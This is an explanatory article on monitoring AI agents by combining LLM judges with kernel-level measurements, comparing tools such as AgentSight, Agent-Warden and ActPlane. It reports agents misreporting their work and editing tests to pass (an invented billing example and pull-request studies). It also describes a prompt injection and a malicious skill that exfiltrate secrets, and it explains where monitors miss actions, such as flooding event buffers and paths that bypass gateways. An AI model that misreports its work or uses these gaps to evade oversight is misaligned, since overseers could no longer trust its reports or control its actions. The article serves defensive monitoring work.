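# Grounding LLM Monitors of AI Agents in Direct Measurements of Behavior

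## What does it mean to ground an LLM monitor in measurements?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can run shell commands, control a browser or call other software through an API, and it continues for many steps until it marks the task as finished. People use agents to repair code, book travel and handle refunds, often with the user's own level of access to files and accounts. Someone then has to check whether the agent did what the user wanted and nothing else. Most organizations can't review every run by hand, so they use software to do it.

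An LLM monitor is a second language model that reads the text record of an agent's run and flags misbehavior. Researchers usually call it an LLM judge when it grades a finished run. Ordinary code can also monitor the agent by recording what it did to the machine, such as which files changed, which programs started, and how many bytes were sent over the network. These records are non-learned measurements, because no trained model helps produce them. Grounding an LLM monitor means making its verdict depend on these measurements as well as on the agent's own text.

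The model inside an agent acts on the machine only through tool calls, which are written requests such as a command line or the name of a file to open. A program called the harness passes each call to the tool and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes its next request. The transcript is the full text record of a run, including messages, tool calls, tool outputs and any recorded reasoning. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a travel-booking agent's last message may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

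### One run, two records

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a billing program. A few minutes later, the agent finishes with the message "I found a rounding error in invoice.py and corrected it. All 48 tests now pass." While the agent worked, instruments on the machine produced the following record.

| Measurement (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Files changed | tests/test_invoice.py: one line replaced. invoice.py: no change |
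| Processes started | 31, including the test runner (three times) and curl, a program for transferring data (once) |
| Last test run | 48 passed, 0 failed |
| Bytes sent off the machine | 18,432, to one outside address |

The claim about the tests is true, but the one about invoice.py is false because only the test file changed. The message also omits the upload. A developer who read only the message would probably accept the fix.

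A developer with only the record would have a different problem, because they couldn't tell whether the recorded actions were appropriate. The old test may have contained a wrong figure, so editing it was correct. The 18 kilobytes may have been a crash report that the company collects on purpose. Neither record shows whether the program now adds up invoices correctly, which is what the developer cares about.

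False closing messages like this occur in practice, though not often. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared what five coding agents wrote about their work with the code they had changed, across 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes, each with a description for the reviewer). A fixed formula rated 1.7% of the descriptions badly inconsistent, but this figure is rough, because the formula found only 55% of the badly inconsistent descriptions in a hand-labeled sample. Annotators also sorted 432 descriptions that matched their changes only partly or not at all. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that the agent had not made.

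### Evidence and verdict

The choice between an AI monitor and a set of rules combines two decisions, one about what evidence to use and one about how to reach a verdict. The evidence can be text that a trained model produced or a record that fixed code made. The verdict can come from a trained model or from a fixed rule. Either kind of evidence can be used with either kind of verdict.

| Evidence | A language model gives the verdict | A fixed rule gives the verdict |
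|---|---|---|
| Text from the agent | A judge reads the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and decides whether the agent handled the case well | A text search flags any closing message without the words "tests now pass" |
| Records from fixed code | A model reads a log of programs started, files opened and connections made, and decides whether it looks like an attack | An alert goes off whenever a program opens a private key |

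In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used a simulated support desk to test a judge that read only the request and the final reply. In one faulty run, the agent refunded the right amount but skipped the eligibility check that the rules required. The final reply was identical with and without that fault, so the judge could not tell the two runs apart.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that gives measurements to a second language model. The tool collects them with eBPF, a Linux facility for recording events inside the operating-system kernel. The second model also reads the agent's own prompts and replies, so strictly speaking the tool draws on both rows of the table. The private-key alert comes from *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), which applies fixed rules to system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. A fixed rule that takes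 in measurements and returns a verdict is a hard-coded check.

Transcripts mix the agent's own account with measurements. The agent writes its messages and can get them wrong, but the harness logs each tool call as the agent issued it, so the log entry is in effect a measurement of the request. The entry does not record what happened as a result.

For reaching verdicts, Anthropic's guide rates code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when an agent does something valid that the grader's author did not expect. For example, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better. A model-based grader handles more variety, but it may give different verdicts on the same run, and its developers have to calibrate it against human judgment.

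Grounding changes the evidence a monitor receives and can leave the verdict to the model. One commercial example is the monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* first described it, this monitor read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two additions. The monitor now receives the current status of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also receives fixed facts about the destination (whether it is public, private or on the trusted list) before the agent uploads code. The command text alone would not be enough, because an upload that is routine when it goes to the team's private repository would be a leak if it went to a public one.

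After these changes, the monitor's miss rate on synthetic attacks from the testing firm Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. The drop cannot be credited entirely to measurement, because Anthropic added new rules about confidential data to the monitor at the same time.

### Detecting and blocking

A monitor can report an action or prevent it. Claude Code's monitor prevents actions by allowing or blocking a tool call before it runs. If the call is blocked, the refusal is returned to the agent, which usually tries another approach. A detector raises an alert after the action has taken effect, either during the run or once it has ended.

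A blocking monitor must decide before an action happens, so it can use only the request and the state of the machine at that moment. A detector can also use the action's effects, such as the number of bytes uploaded. In the billing example, blocking outside connections would have prevented the 18-kilobyte upload, but the developer might never have learned what the agent was trying to send. A detector would have reported the address and size of the upload, but only after the data had been sent.

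Bühler and colleagues wanted to audit skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They chose detection over blocking because a sandbox that blocks a malicious skill's first forbidden step also prevents every later step that depends on it, so the auditor sees only the beginning of the attack. *AgentSpy* lets the attack run to its end inside an isolated virtual machine and raises an alert at each step that matches a rule. This approach suits vetting a skill before use, but it would be a bad tradeoff on a live machine with real keys, where the attack could do real harm.

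### Scoring a monitor

Three rates describe how well a monitor does, but published work doesn't always use their names consistently. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that some work used "false alarm rate" to mean the share of harmless events flagged, while other work used it to mean the share of alarms that were false. Still other work gave a formula for it that calculated the share of attacks missed.

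Recall, written r, is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of good runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are bad, and it depends on a further quantity, p, the share of all runs that are bad. Out of all runs, a fraction pr are bad and flagged, and a fraction (1 − p)f are good and flagged, so

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

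Anthropic's first published tests of Claude Code's monitor give realistic values for r and f. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, so r is 0.83, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, so f is 0.004. These figures count single actions, whereas the definitions use runs, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Then 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, of which the monitor stops 83, and 99,900 harmless ones, of which it stops about 400. Precision is 83/483, or 17%. It would be 68% if one action in 100 were dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 were.

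Better recall hardly improves precision. At a base rate of one in 1,000, perfect recall would raise the monitor's precision to only 20%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 29%. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

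A small test set gives only a rough estimate of f, the false-positive rate. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, which puts its precision at 1.00, but that result is also compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, precision would be 0.55 if 5% of runs were faulty.

A false-block rate of 0.4% per action also means a much higher rate per run. If errors were independent, a run of 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false block. Each such error makes the agent retry if the monitor is blocking, or takes a person some time to read if it is detecting.

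Many LLM monitors return a suspicion score, and their operators choose the threshold for an alarm. For these monitors, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad run above a random good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on p, which is an advantage but can also make it misleading. For a check with only yes-or-no outputs, the AUROC is (1 + r − f)/2, with ties counted as half. On the figures above, Claude Code's monitor would score 0.913, and so would a detector that caught every bad action and flagged 17.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 100 were bad, precision would be 68% for Claude Code's monitor and about 5% for the other detector.

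### The case for text and the case for measurement

Many kinds of misbehavior are misbehavior because of their purpose, which a monitor can learn from text. Zheng and colleagues argue that in a log of system events, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a malicious program. They call the distance between low-level events and their meaning for the task the semantic gap. Text also shows what the user has permitted. A version of Anthropic's monitor that read only tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it also blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

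This is a better argument for reading the user's words than for reading the agent's. When Anthropic's engineers also showed the monitor the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it did worse on their set of real dangerous actions. They suspect that the longer transcript was harder to read and that the agent's framing influenced the monitor's verdict. They still regard monitoring an agent's reasoning as a complement to monitoring its actions, because recorded reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless.

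Direct measurements are useful because a transcript can omit some of what an agent's code does. Bühler and colleagues followed an agent that was checking a bibliography for fabricated references. The agent ran a few lines of code, which the transcript shows as a single action, but the system-level record shows 35 connections to the reference database Crossref. They also describe a doctored version of the skill for that task, with an added instruction to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the check that the agent expected. The transcript shows one tool call that finishes normally, while the system calls show a program opening a private key and then connecting to an unfamiliar host.

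This can happen even if nobody lies, and the agent may not know what the script did. A more capable LLM monitor would not help much unless it also received the contents of the script, because the upload does not appear in the text. Measurements also have the advantage of not depending on the agent's honesty or its understanding of its own actions.

Direct measurements still record an action's effects but not its purpose. This hardly matters for the stolen keys, because almost no coding task requires sending a private key to a stranger's server, so a fixed rule written in advance can flag it. The edited test in the billing example is harder to judge, because the same one-line change could be a repair or a cheat, and the file record would be identical in both cases.

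## How are system calls, file changes and network traffic recorded?

A program must make a system call to open a file, start another program or send data, because the operating-system kernel controls the disk, the processor and the network card. When an agent runs a script through its harness, the script and every program it starts make their own system calls. Software that logs these calls can therefore produce most of the figures in the billing example.

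### Recording events with eBPF

Falco, Tetragon and Tracee, three open-source security tools, use eBPF to run small logging programs inside the Linux kernel. As *eBPF Documentation* explains, the developer picks a hook, a point in running code that triggers the program. Ready-made hooks cover system calls, network events and many kernel functions. For anything else, the developer can place a kernel probe on almost any kernel function, or a user probe on a function in an application.

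The kernel then checks the program and rejects it if it could crash the system, read memory outside its bounds or run forever. Otherwise, the kernel translates the program into machine code and attaches it to the hook. The program then runs whenever any process reaches the hook. It copies the details of the event into memory shared with an ordinary program, which writes the log.

Tetragon's documentation shows the log of a shell command that fetches a web page with curl. The log has separate entries for the start of the shell, the start of curl, curl's connection to an outside address and curl's exit. Each start entry gives the program's path and arguments, the user, the working folder and the time, along with the same details for the parent process.

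Falco compares each event with fixed rules and sends an alert when one matches. Its default rules cover events such as writes to system folders, unexpected network connections and the start of a shell. Tracee's events range from plain facts about system activity to detections of suspicious patterns, according to Aqua Security's *Welcome to Tracee Documentation*. Default rules may need changes for agents. A coding agent starts a new shell for nearly every command, while a new shell on a server that only answers web requests may deserve an alert.

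### Tying a process to the agent

The kernel gives each process a number but has no category for agents, so the logging software must work out which processes belong to an agent. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, traced three coding agents for the security company Sysdig and found that each ran differently. Codex ran as its own program, and Claude Code ran on Bun, which executes JavaScript. Gemini CLI ran on the machine's shared copy of Node, another JavaScript runtime, so it had the same program name as any other Node software.

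Once the logging software has found the agent's first process, it can follow the rest by watching processes start. A Linux process usually starts another program by calling fork to copy itself. The copy, called the child, then calls execve to replace its code with the new program. The software keeps a list that begins with the agent's first process. Whenever a process on the list forks, the software adds the child, so the list comes to include the first process's children, their children and so on.

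These lists grow quickly. In one session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured, the agent ran a command and returned the result to its model five times. This took 10 seconds and produced 64 execve events, while the developer saw a single reply.

The list can still be incomplete. Tetragon's *Selectors* warns that the option for following a program's children misses any child that started before the operator installed the rule, so the rule has to be in place before the agent starts. If a process outlives its parent, Linux assigns it a new parent, often the system's main service manager. Software that looks up the parent after that will find the wrong one. Linux also reuses process numbers, so a later, unrelated program could be matched to an old entry. Tetragon avoids this by giving each program start an identifier that combines the machine's name, a clock reading and the process number.

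Following child processes also misses work that the agent hands to a program that was already running. If the agent asks a database server to delete a table, the system calls come from the server, which is not the agent's descendant.

### Filtering and lost events

A busy machine reads and writes files constantly, and passing every event from the kernel to the logging program takes processor time. Tetragon therefore filters events inside the kernel and passes on only those that match. According to Tetragon's *Overview*, this drastically reduces overhead. An operator might keep only writes to one password file, or only events from one program. But nobody can later recover the events that the filter discarded. A filter limited to system folders would have left no record of the edited test in the billing example.

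Falco's *Kernel Events* gives two reasons why Falco's log may be incomplete. First, by default, Falco records only the system calls that its active rules need, plus a basic set for tracking processes and files, and it normally ignores frequent calls such as write. Second, Falco can lose events it was set to record, because the kernel drops an event if the memory it shares with Falco is full. Falco checks once a second how many events the kernel has dropped. The operator can set Falco to ignore the loss, log it, send an alert or shut down.

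A count of events is therefore a minimum unless the software reports that it lost none. If events were missing from the billing example's log, "31 processes started" would mean that at least 31 had started.

### Files

The simplest way to find changed files is to compare the folder before and after the run. A modern hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a short number, and in practice two different files never get the same number. A script can save the hash of every file before the agent starts, hash the files again at the end and list those that appeared, disappeared or changed. If it also saved a snapshot, meaning a copy of the files, it can produce a diff, which lists the lines that differ. This is how the record in the billing example could show that one line of the test file had changed.

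The comparison needs no kernel access and doesn't depend on catching each event, but it shows only the difference between two moments. If the agent weakens a test, runs it and restores it, the hashes will match. Reading a file doesn't change its hash either, so the comparison would miss the theft of a private key. It also can't identify who made a change. If the developer edits a file during the run, that edit appears alongside the agent's. Giving the agent its own copy of the folder removes this last problem.

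Access records cover the time in between. Linux has many system calls that can read or write a file, and software that hooked only the common ones would miss accesses made through the others. Tetragon's *Filename access* recommends three hooks deeper in the kernel. The first is a permission check for ordinary reads and writes, direct copies between files and several faster methods. The second catches memory mapping, which lets a program attach a file to its own memory and then read or change it without further system calls, so the log can show that the program mapped the file, but not each later access. The third catches calls that shorten or lengthen a file.

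This recipe filters by file name, so Tetragon produces no event if a program opens the file under a name that the rule does not list. Linux allows one file to have several names through hard links. A hash comparison would still detect a changed file, because it checks the contents.

Linux also has an older and simpler facility, inotify, which reports changes in chosen folders. Its manual page, *inotify(7)*, lists several limits that matter for watching an agent:

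- It does not report which process or user caused an event.
- It merges identical events that arrive in a row, so it cannot reliably count them.
- It misses changes made through memory mapping.
- It does not cover subfolders automatically. When a new one appears, files may already be inside by the time the software starts watching it.

Inotify can still show that something touched the tests folder, but a monitor would need process information from another source to determine whether the agent did it.

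### Network traffic

For each connection, a kernel log can record the program, the time, and the address and port at both ends. In Tetragon's curl example, the connection entry contains only the two addresses and ports. Port 443 indicates HTTPS, which is encrypted web traffic.

A connection does not prove that the program transferred anything useful. The curl process in that example reached the server, so the log shows a connection. But it could not verify the site's certificate (exit code 60), so it never fetched the page.

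The software can count bytes by adding up the return values of successful send calls or by reading the kernel's totals for a connection. The result depends on where it counts, because encryption adds a little to the data, and the network card also sends packet headers and resends lost packets. Compression can make the total much smaller than the original file. A count such as 18,432 bytes can therefore distinguish a short status message from the upload of a whole database, but it will rarely match the size of a particular file.

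Encryption hides the content of a request, the reply and the exact page on the site. An observer can still see the addresses, the timing and the amount of data, and often the site's name, because the program usually has to look up the site's address first. This may not be enough to tell where data went. For example, on a code-hosting service, uploads to the team's private repository and to a public repository can go to the same address and port.

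Sometimes another record supplies the missing detail. Tetragon's log of the curl example contains the full web address because the user typed it as an argument, and the start entry includes arguments. The log would not contain the address if a script had assembled it internally.

### AgentSight: joining the agent's text to its actions

A user probe can also copy data before it is encrypted. AgentSight, the tool from Zheng and colleagues, uses such probes to record the traffic between an agent and the company that hosts its language model. It places them on SSL_write and SSL_read, the functions in a common encryption library that send and receive protected data. The probes copy the text while it is readable, and AgentSight reassembles replies that arrive in pieces. The resulting record of prompts and model answers is called the intent stream. This method doesn't require modifying the agent,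 but a program with its own encryption code would need probes in other places.

The action stream comes from the kernel and records when programs start, open files and connect to other machines. AgentSight follows forks and program starts as described above, and its filter inside the kernel passes on only events from the agent and its descendants.

AgentSight then has to decide which action followed from which answer. It combines three signals:

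- **Process lineage:** the action came from the agent's process or a descendant.
- **Timing:** the action came shortly after a model's answer, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Argument matching:** a file name, web address or command in the answer also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model's answer contains a curl command, and a child process of the agent starts curl with the same address 50 milliseconds later. All three signals agree, so the link is hard to doubt. If the agent instead starts a script that waits ten minutes and then connects to an address stored in its own code, only the lineage links the connection to the agent. Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together establish causes definitively. That claim is too strong, because the method relies partly on two events happening close together in time.

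Finally, AgentSight turns the linked events into a structured log and gives it to a second language model instructed to act as a security analyst. This model returns an explanation and a confidence score. It runs separately from the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much recording slows an agent by timing Claude Code on three tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without.

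| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average increase is 2.9%, but three runs are too few for a precise estimate. The writing task took 1.1 seconds longer, and a hosted language model's response time can easily vary by that much. Compiling, which normally starts many programs and opens many files, had the smallest increase. This suggests that recording kernel events adds little time and that some of the larger increases may be chance. The timings also don't cover the cost of running the second model.

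The security test used a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read. Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a C program whose README led to a web page containing such an instruction. The instruction was to read /etc/passwd, the machine's list of user accounts, and send it to an outside server as though this were part of the build. The agent complied. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the run a high attack score because the actions did not fit the task.

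Sending /etc/passwd to an outside machine was suspicious because the agent's task gave no reason to do so. Reading the file is not itself a sign of an attack, since many ordinary programs read it to turn user numbers into names, and outside connections are normal during a build.

Two other tests concerned wasted work. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop and its cause. In the other, AgentSight recorded 3,153 merged events from six coding agents and showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

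All three tests are case studies of runs in which something went wrong. Zheng and colleagues did not report how often the second model raises an alarm on harmless runs (its false-positive rate), so its precision cannot be calculated. One detected attack is also very weak evidence about recall.

### Agent-Warden: following influence through files

AgentSight's links depend largely on the agent's family of processes, but an agent can also affect a program outside that family by leaving a file for it to read. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this case. The tool uses eBPF, and no language model, to record when processes start and end, when they switch to a new program, and when they read, write or rename a regular file. It checks the result of each call and ignores failed attempts.

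Agent-Warden gives the agent's process a mark and spreads it by four rules:

1. A new process inherits its parent's mark.
2. A marked process marks any file that it writes.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

The mark is attached to the file itself, so it remains when the file is renamed. In the test scenario, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and then renamed it. Later, an unrelated script on the same machine read the file, and Agent-Warden connected that read to the agent. Langfuse, which logs what an agent application reports about its own activity, missed the connection because the second script had never reported to it. In one trace, Agent-Warden made such a connection tens of seconds after the agent had finished.

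Cui and colleagues ran this scenario 30 times for each combination of two tool versions and two machines. They inspected every result by hand and found the expected chain in all 120 runs. This shows that the rules work repeatably on one scripted case, but not how accurate they are in general use. The test did not mix harmless and harmful activity, so it can't be used to measure recall or a false-positive rate.

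The rules deliberately mark too much. A parent process gets a mark when its child ends, even if the parent never used the child's output. A backup program that reads one of the agent's files would become marked, and so would everything the program wrote afterwards. Cui and colleagues mention that the fourth rule sometimes marks the system's service manager instead of the real parent. Every service the manager started later would then inherit the mark under the first rule. A mark therefore means that the agent could have influenced something, and a person or a further check would have to establish whether it did.

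The overhead test repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times, over 90 rounds. Recording increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% and processor time in the kernel by 0.6% to 3.7%. On the faster machine, the differences were smaller than their standard deviations. This test is more demanding for the recorder than AgentSight's because the machine never pauses to wait for a language model.

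Agent-Warden does not record network traffic, memory-mapped access or file operations made through io_uring, a fast file interface, so a mark can fail to spread if a program uses one of these. Marks also disappear when the machine restarts and can disappear when it runs short of memory.

### Exact numbers and attributed numbers

Most measurements combine a number that the machine can establish exactly with an assumption about whose action it was or what it meant.

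| Measurement | What it establishes | What it leaves to assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of a file before and after | Whether the contents differ | That only the agent could have changed the file |
| Number of programs started | How many starts the log contains | That the kernel dropped none and that the list of descendants is complete |
| Bytes sent by a process | The total at the point of counting | That the process was working for the agent |
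| Destination of a connection | An address and a port | Who controls that address |
| AgentSight's link from answer to action | That both happened, and when | That the answer caused the action |
| Agent-Warden's mark on a file | That a chain of recorded events leads back to the agent | That information passed along the whole chain |

Isolating the agent makes many of the assumptions safer. If the agent has a virtual machine to itself, it causes nearly everything unusual that happens there, and a total for the whole machine may be enough. On a developer's laptop, that total also includes activity from the browser, the mail program and the developer. Hernández and Lo Prete call attribution the first challenge because a rule about what agents may do cannot work until the software can identify which processes are agents.

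### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Even an exact measurement is unreliable if the agent can change it. An agent that runs with the user's permissions can edit any log the user can edit. An agent that can write to the list of saved hashes could change a test and then replace its old hash with the new one.

Logging inside the kernel is better protected. By default, only a process with root access (full control of the machine) or a specific privilege can load an eBPF program, and the kernel keeps loaded programs in read-only memory. An agent with an ordinary user account cannot remove or rewrite the probes. An agent with root access can stop the logger, so Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has no control over the kernel. They also have to trust the hardware, the eBPF system and the program that loads their probes.

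A probe's accuracy also depends on where it reads its data. When a program asks to open a file, the file's name is at first in the program's own memory. A malicious program can let the probe read a harmless name, then replace it before the kernel uses it. Tetragon's developers avoid this by placing hooks deeper in the kernel, where the probe reads the kernel's own data, which an ordinary program cannot alter.

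An agent without special privileges could still try to fill the shared memory with meaningless events so that the kernel drops the important ones. Falco's count of dropped events would reveal the attempt, but the dropped events could not be recovered.

Some tools offer weaker protection in exchange for easier installation. Prempti, an experimental tool related to Falco, applies Falco's rules to an agent's tool calls before they run and needs no root access. Grasso warns in *Introducing Prempti* that a determined agent might find a way around it. Prempti also receives only the commands that the agent declares, so if the agent compiles and runs a program, Prempti receives those two commands but no record of what the program does.

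Sending each entry to another machine as soon as it arrives adds protection at any level. An agent that later gained root access could stop or forge new entries, but it could not erase those already sent.

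## Which of an agent's actions does each measurement point record?

Even a log that the agent cannot edit contains only the actions that pass through the point where the software records them. For example, a company may send its agent's tool requests through a gateway, a program that checks each request before forwarding it to the tool's server. The gateway's log will have no entry for a file that the harness writes directly to disk. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) worked out which actions each recording point should cover, then compared several products' logs with an independent record from the kernel.

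The products are runtime controls, meaning software that checks an agent's actions during the run and can usually block them. A control is also a measurement point because it logs each decision.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues first listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. Several are calls to a tool server, either over the network or on the same machine. Others include programs that the harness starts, network connections to anything other than a tool server, tasks handed to another agent, and jobs left with a scheduler. The list groups actions by route, so writing a file falls under one path if a tool server does it and another if the harness's own code does. Two AI models proposed and reviewed candidate lists alongside the researchers. Another team could reasonably divide the paths differently, so percentages of the 15 are only rough guides.

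They then took eight placements from existing products and derived the outcome for every pair of path and placement. A path counts as checked if it goes through the control's decision point. It counts as prevented if something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and as bypassed if neither applies. Some outcomes depend on how the operator connects the parts.

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Bypassed |
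|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with other outbound traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same again, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
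| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel measurement point misses only tool functions that run inside the harness and change nothing but the harness's memory. These functions make no system calls, so the kernel has no event to record.

Five paths are out of reach for every placement except the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness's own code issues directly
- traffic through a helper program on the same machine
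- jobs submitted to a scheduler or similar service
- processes that keep running after the tool call has returned
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

The kernel placement covers four of these outright, but it covers scheduled jobs only if their later execution reaches a hook. Most of the products Toyoda and colleagues classified use the narrower placements, and gateways are the largest group.

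### Testing a control against an independent record

A reader cannot tell from a control's log what the control missed. If a gateway receives only half of an agent's actions, its log will look as orderly as a complete one. The guardscope tests therefore ran Tracee on the host machine as the reference, and a program compared each control's log with Tracee's.

The test workload has 15 actions. Seven are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start processes, open network connections or access credentials without a tool call. Together they exercise four of the 15 paths.

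The test program feeds the harness a fixed script of actions instead of using a live language model, which might choose different actions on each run or skip some. With a live model, the researchers would have to work out whether a log entry was missing because the control had missed the action or because the agent had never taken it. Replaying the same script also means that a difference between two controls cannot come from the agent's choices. However, the results don't show how often real agents use each path.

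Before counting anything, the test program issues an action that the policy must deny, and it continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. This check catches a control that is running but not enforcing anything. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes how this can happen with its Agent Governance Toolkit, the main gateway control in these tests. If a developer forgets to load the policy files, the toolkit allows every action, but its dashboard can still display the status "governed".

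When a control logs that it denied an action, the comparison program also checks that the kernel record contains no trace of the action's effect. Each tool call carries an identifier that the control must repeat in its log, which exposes invented entries.

| Placement | Tool calls (7) | Other actions (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Checked the HTTP calls only | Checked none |
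| The same gateway, with other outbound traffic blocked | Checked the HTTP calls only | Checked none; the block prevented 2 |
| The three placements in the harness | Checked all 7 | Checked none |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | Checked none | Checked 7 |

The kernel control, ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), turns written rules into eBPF checks and can block an operation or end the process responsible. In the guardscope run, it allowed six actions and stopped one, a process it killed at the start. It missed all seven tool calls, and it missed one outbound network action because of a documented gap in its hooks.

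Seven of 15 actions is a much weaker result than 13 of 15 paths. The derived table lists both tested kinds of tool-server call as checked from the kernel, but the runs showed the opposite, so the measured and derived results disagree on two of the four exercised paths. Toyoda and colleagues nevertheless write that the runs confirmed the derived outcomes, including those for the kernel. That is fair only if the kernel column is an upper limit, which is how they treat it elsewhere. They attribute the shortfall to the installed hooks, because a kernel control checks a channel only if one of its hooks covers it. Tracee also worked from the kernel and supplied the reference record for the whole workload, so working from the kernel did not itself cause the shortfall.

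The figure of seven also applies only to one version of one tool, ActPlane. Its programs failed to load on two other Linux kernels that the researchers tried, so an operator using either kernel would have had no coverage from it. The gateway results are more stable. Two independently written harnesses gave identical counts with the basic gateway, as did two processor types for most placements. The coverage figures for the 11 paths that the workload did not exercise still rest on analysis alone.

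### Coverage and meaning

If an agent reads the file /data/r.txt with a tool called read_file, each measurement point that covers the action records it differently.

| Measurement point | Record of the same action |
|---|---|
| Gateway | The request: the tool's name, the file path and the message headers |
| Harness permission check | The tool's name, the file path and the point in the session |
| Policy engine inside the harness | The file path, as the value of an argument |
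| Kernel | A system call that opened the path, the process that made it and that process's parent |

The gateway receives the full request but checks only one to three paths. The kernel covers most paths, but its log contains only file paths, network addresses and process history. The log doesn't identify the tool or the session, and it mixes the agent's events with those of every other program on the machine. A gateway can log a request to refund an order with the order number and amount, but a kernel log would show it only as data sent to an address.

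*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage from fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is whether each entry keeps enough fields for someone to reconstruct the action. A log that notes every database call but omits the queries has high coverage and low fidelity. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field the record omits, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. For example, nobody could tell from a kernel log of every outgoing connection whether a person had approved each email beforehand.

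The rules that software projects write for their agents often depend on such missing fields. In the ActPlane study, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the agent instruction files of 64 popular projects. Kernel hooks can match about 45% of these rules, which concern commands, file accesses, connections, or the order in which they happen. Another 38% concern the contents of files, and 17% concern reasoning, communication or style, so even a kernel monitor that covered every path could decide fewer than half of the rules. The shares are approximate because language models assigned the labels and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

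ActPlane showed the same limits on 361 workplace tasks. Without it, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. In the remaining 28, the harm was in a chat message, the text written to a file, or a change inside a separate service such as a database. Even perfect kernel rules could not have caught the harmful chat messages, because they left nothing for the kernel to match.

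A gateway's records are fuller but still incomplete. According to Microsoft, the toolkit's audit log contains what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. If a web service answers an allowed request with out-of-date data, the log entry looks the same as if the data were current.

### Combining measurement points

Running several controls closes gaps only if the controls have different gaps. The three paths that a gateway can check without special setup are all among the five that the harness's own checks cover. Adding a gateway to those checks gives the operator the message headers and a second copy of each request, but no newly checked path. In the guardscope runs, this combination checked the seven tool calls, as the harness's checks alone had done, and none of the other eight actions.

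Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining placements adds detail but not coverage, though their table suggests small exceptions. A gateway can check tool calls nested inside other tools, and some requests that aren't tool calls, if the operator routes them through it. Harness checks miss both. The table marks both as bypassed for the combined placement too, even though that placement includes a gateway. Combining the other placements still doesn't cover the five paths that only the kernel position covers.

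Harness checks and kernel checks overlap much less. The harness placements covered all seven tool calls, and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions. If running them together did not change these results, they would cover 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers this way but did not run that combination.

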